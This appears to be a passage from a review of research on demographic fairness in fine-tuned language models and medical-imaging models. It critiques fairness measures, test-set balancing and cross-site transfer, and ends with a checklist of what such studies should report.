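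The study also found that fine-tuning narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups but widened the gaps in the size of errors. The second finding depends on the choice of measure. The researchers took the difference between the highest and lowest errors among the groups and divided it by the highest. This ratio rose from 0.280 to 0.336 on average.

The absolute gap still shrank among groups defined by age and ethnicity. The largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 of the answer scale, and the smallest fell from 0.232 to 0.145. The difference between them narrowed from 0.081 to 0.070, but rose from 26% to 33% as a share of the largest error. Predictions improved for every group, though Malay people aged 55 to 64 had the largest error both before and after training.

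### Groups left out of training

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* provides a stricter test, because both the groups and the questions were new. The researchers trained models on the answers of 22 groups of Americans, then tested them on other groups and on surveys about different topics. They measured

relative improvement = (D_before − D_after) / (D_before − D_min)

where D is the Wasserstein distance between predicted and real answers. D_min is the distance that would remain from sampling a limited number of respondents. For people aged 18 to 29, whom the training data did not include as a group, the distance fell from 0.185 to 0.096 and D_min was 0.023, so the improvement was 55%.

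Llama 2 7B improved by an average of 46.7% on the training groups and 43.1% on the new ones. The models also improved on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, and the distance there was 39% to 42% smaller than with the best alternative method.

A model could achieve this by predicting Americans' answers better in general, without using the group label. To check, the researchers gave the model one group's label and compared its predictions with another group's answers. Among real people, answers differ more between groups whose education levels are further apart. The fine-tuned model's predictions followed the same pattern, but the original model's did not. The group label therefore affected the fine-tuned model's predictions in roughly the right way.

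The training data included only two education groups, people who had not finished high school and college graduates. Three of the four new education levels lay between them, so the model may have predicted answers between those of the two training groups. The test doesn't show how well the model would predict the views of a group unlike any in the training data, such as a religious minority.

*PHORECAST* (2025) fine-tuned models to predict people's responses to public health messages, and reports that a Llama model's accuracy on unseen groups rose by about 20%.

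In their offensiveness study, Wang and colleagues found that demographics help more with group averages than with individuals. When training a Llama model, they also left out five groups, including people from Brazil, people from Oceania and people over 50.

| Measure | Groups in training | Groups left out |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for individual judgements | 0.349 | 0.352 |
| Squared error for group averages | 0.255 | 0.310 |
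| Squared error for population averages | 0.070 | 0.122 |

Judging by the individual scores, the model did no worse on the five groups left out of training, but its error for population averages was 74% higher for them. However, these groups may simply be harder to predict, and averages over fewer annotators are noisier. It would be fairer to compare the model with one trained on these five groups, testing both on the same people.

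In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on two others. Models that reasoned about demographics predicted population averages with a squared error of 0.088, compared with 0.150 for models that saw only the text. Their F1 for individual judgements was slightly lower, at 0.345 compared with 0.362. The benefit for averages therefore carried over to new datasets, but there was still no benefit for individual judgements.

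### The housing-placement audit

In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) examined a task where errors could affect people's access to housing. The data came from 471 clients of a nonprofit that works with homeless people. The models predicted the best placement each client would reach: the street, a temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

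The input was a text version of each client's record, including race, gender and earlier placements. Some versions also included a language model's summary of outreach workers' case notes. For each outcome, the researchers measured the gap between each group's true positive rate and the rate for all clients with that outcome. The table shows the largest gap.

| Model | Accuracy | Largest opportunity gap |
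|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a simpler model | 0.612 | 0.174 |
| Llama 70B without fine-tuning | 0.232 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned with case-note summaries | 0.686 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned with summaries and the most predictive feature highlighted | 0.686 | 0.470 |

The highlighted feature was the client's best placement before 2019. Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplified disparities, probably because the data had about four men for every woman. They also conclude that summaries can reduce these disparities. They suggest that emphasising past placements reinforced earlier inequality in access to housing.

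The increase in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence about the gaps is much weaker. The researchers used 15% of the data for testing, about 71 people, including about 14 women. If five of those women remained on the street and the model correctly predicted this for three of them, the true positive rate for women would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 88%.

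If 20 men had the same outcome, changing the prediction for one woman would change the women's gap from the overall rate by 16 points, which is more than the difference between 0.209 and 0.097. Two or three more changed predictions could account for the rise to 0.470. The table also reports the largest gap across five racial and gender groups and four outcomes, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be high even if a model treats every group equally.

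The original Llama model's low accuracy also complicates the comparison. A model that never predicts an outcome has a true positive rate of zero for every group, and therefore no gap between groups. The gap may have grown after fine-tuning partly because the model began to recognise outcomes it had previously missed for nearly everyone.

The audit doesn't show that the model used gender as a shortcut. Lee and colleagues also tried removing race and gender from the input and adding artificial records of women to the training data, but neither change consistently improved accuracy or fairness. With race and gender removed, other parts of the record could still act as proxies for them.

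### Balanced tests and natural tests

Li and colleagues found that the make-up of the test set strongly affects how fair a model appears. They tested GPT-4o-mini on income prediction, using several methods to choose the solved examples in the prompt. They used two test sets of 512 people each, one with equal numbers in each combination of group and income and the other sampled at random.

When they switched from the balanced set to the random one, average SPD rose by 138.4%, EOD by 49.7% and average odds difference by 36.2%. They argue that earlier studies of prompting reported favourable results partly because their test sets were balanced. The next table shows the averages for each attribute, including those for prompts without examples.

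| Measure | Balanced test | Random test |
|---|---|---|
| SPD by sex | 0.074 | 0.162 |
| EOD by sex | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| SPD by race | 0.057 | 0.115 |
| EOD by race | 0.090 | 0.172 |

A change in SPD is expected even if the model treats both groups in the same way. With equal true and false positive rates in the two groups,

SPD = |TPR − FPR| × |π_A − π_B|

where TPR and FPR are those rates and π is the share of each group with the favourable label. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, and the model identifies 60% of high earners and wrongly flags 10% of other people. SPD is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 points, in a random sample and zero in a balanced one.

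EOD compares only people with the same label, so balancing shouldn't change it much. It barely changed for sex but almost doubled for race, and small sample sizes may explain part of the increase. If 15% of the random sample belonged to the smaller racial group and 15% of those people had high incomes, that group's true positive rate would be estimated from about 12 people. If the true positive rate were really 60% in both groups and the larger group had about 110 high earners, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 12 points. In the balanced set, with 128 people per cell, chance would produce an average gap of about 5 points.

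These results are compatible with using balanced sets to find shortcuts. Balancing removes the part of SPD that comes from real differences in income and leaves the part that comes from treating people with the same income differently. A complete shortcut still shows up, since a rule that uses only gender has an SPD of 100 points on both balanced and unbalanced sets.

Researchers can't directly measure how often each group will receive a favourable prediction in use from a test set balanced across groups and labels. They need data with the natural mix of groups and labels, or they can reweight the results for each combination of group and label to match that mix.

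### Whether fairness carries over to new sites

The clearest evidence on this question comes from medical imaging. In *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied five methods for correcting shortcuts. The methods reduced fairness gaps in the original data, but the reduction often did not carry over to five external hospitals.

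In a larger study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from one source and tested them on five others. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often the models missed an illness. Models that were more accurate on the original data were consistently more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

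The gap at a new site depends on how much the error rate changes for each group:

new gap = old gap + change for women − change for men

One model for identifying X-rays with no sign of disease wrongly cleared ill men and women at almost the same rate in its original data. On data from another hospital, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of about 3 points.

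Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a model when developers have no data from the new site. On average, models chosen for having the least demographic information in their internal representations had smaller gaps at new sites than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the original data. Adversarial training gave the best average result of the methods they tested.

External tests of accuracy can also miss a fairness problem. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* took models that predict deaths in intensive care and tested them across US hospitals. Differences in performance between racial groups did not follow the same pattern across hospitals as overall accuracy and calibration.

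No one appears to have run an equivalent test on language models, which would mean fine-tuning them to reduce a demographic gap on one dataset and then measuring the gap at several new sites. Wang and colleagues came close by testing transfer between offensiveness datasets, but they measured prediction quality instead of gaps between groups. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' diabetes study, including demographics widened the gender gap in one hospital's data and narrowed it in another's, which gives some reason to expect the same problem in language models.

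### What a study should report

A study that claims to have removed or avoided a demographic shortcut should report at least these results:

- The number of people, as well as examples, in the training and test sets, and the number in each test cell.
- Accuracy in every cell, on natural data and on a balanced or reversed set, with confidence intervals that allow for several examples from one person.
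- SPD and EOD on natural data, with the direction of each gap and the real rate of the outcome in each group.
- Accuracy on new people and, if the same texts or questions recur, on new people with new texts or questions.
- The same measures for the original model, for a model fine-tuned without the attribute and, where items recur, for a rule that gives each item's most common training answer.
- The flip rate when the attribute changes, alongside the rate for rewordings of similar size.
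- Results for at least one group or dataset left out of training, compared with a model that did train on it.
- The variation between several training runs.

For cells with only a few people, a count such as "3 of 5" is more informative than a percentage.
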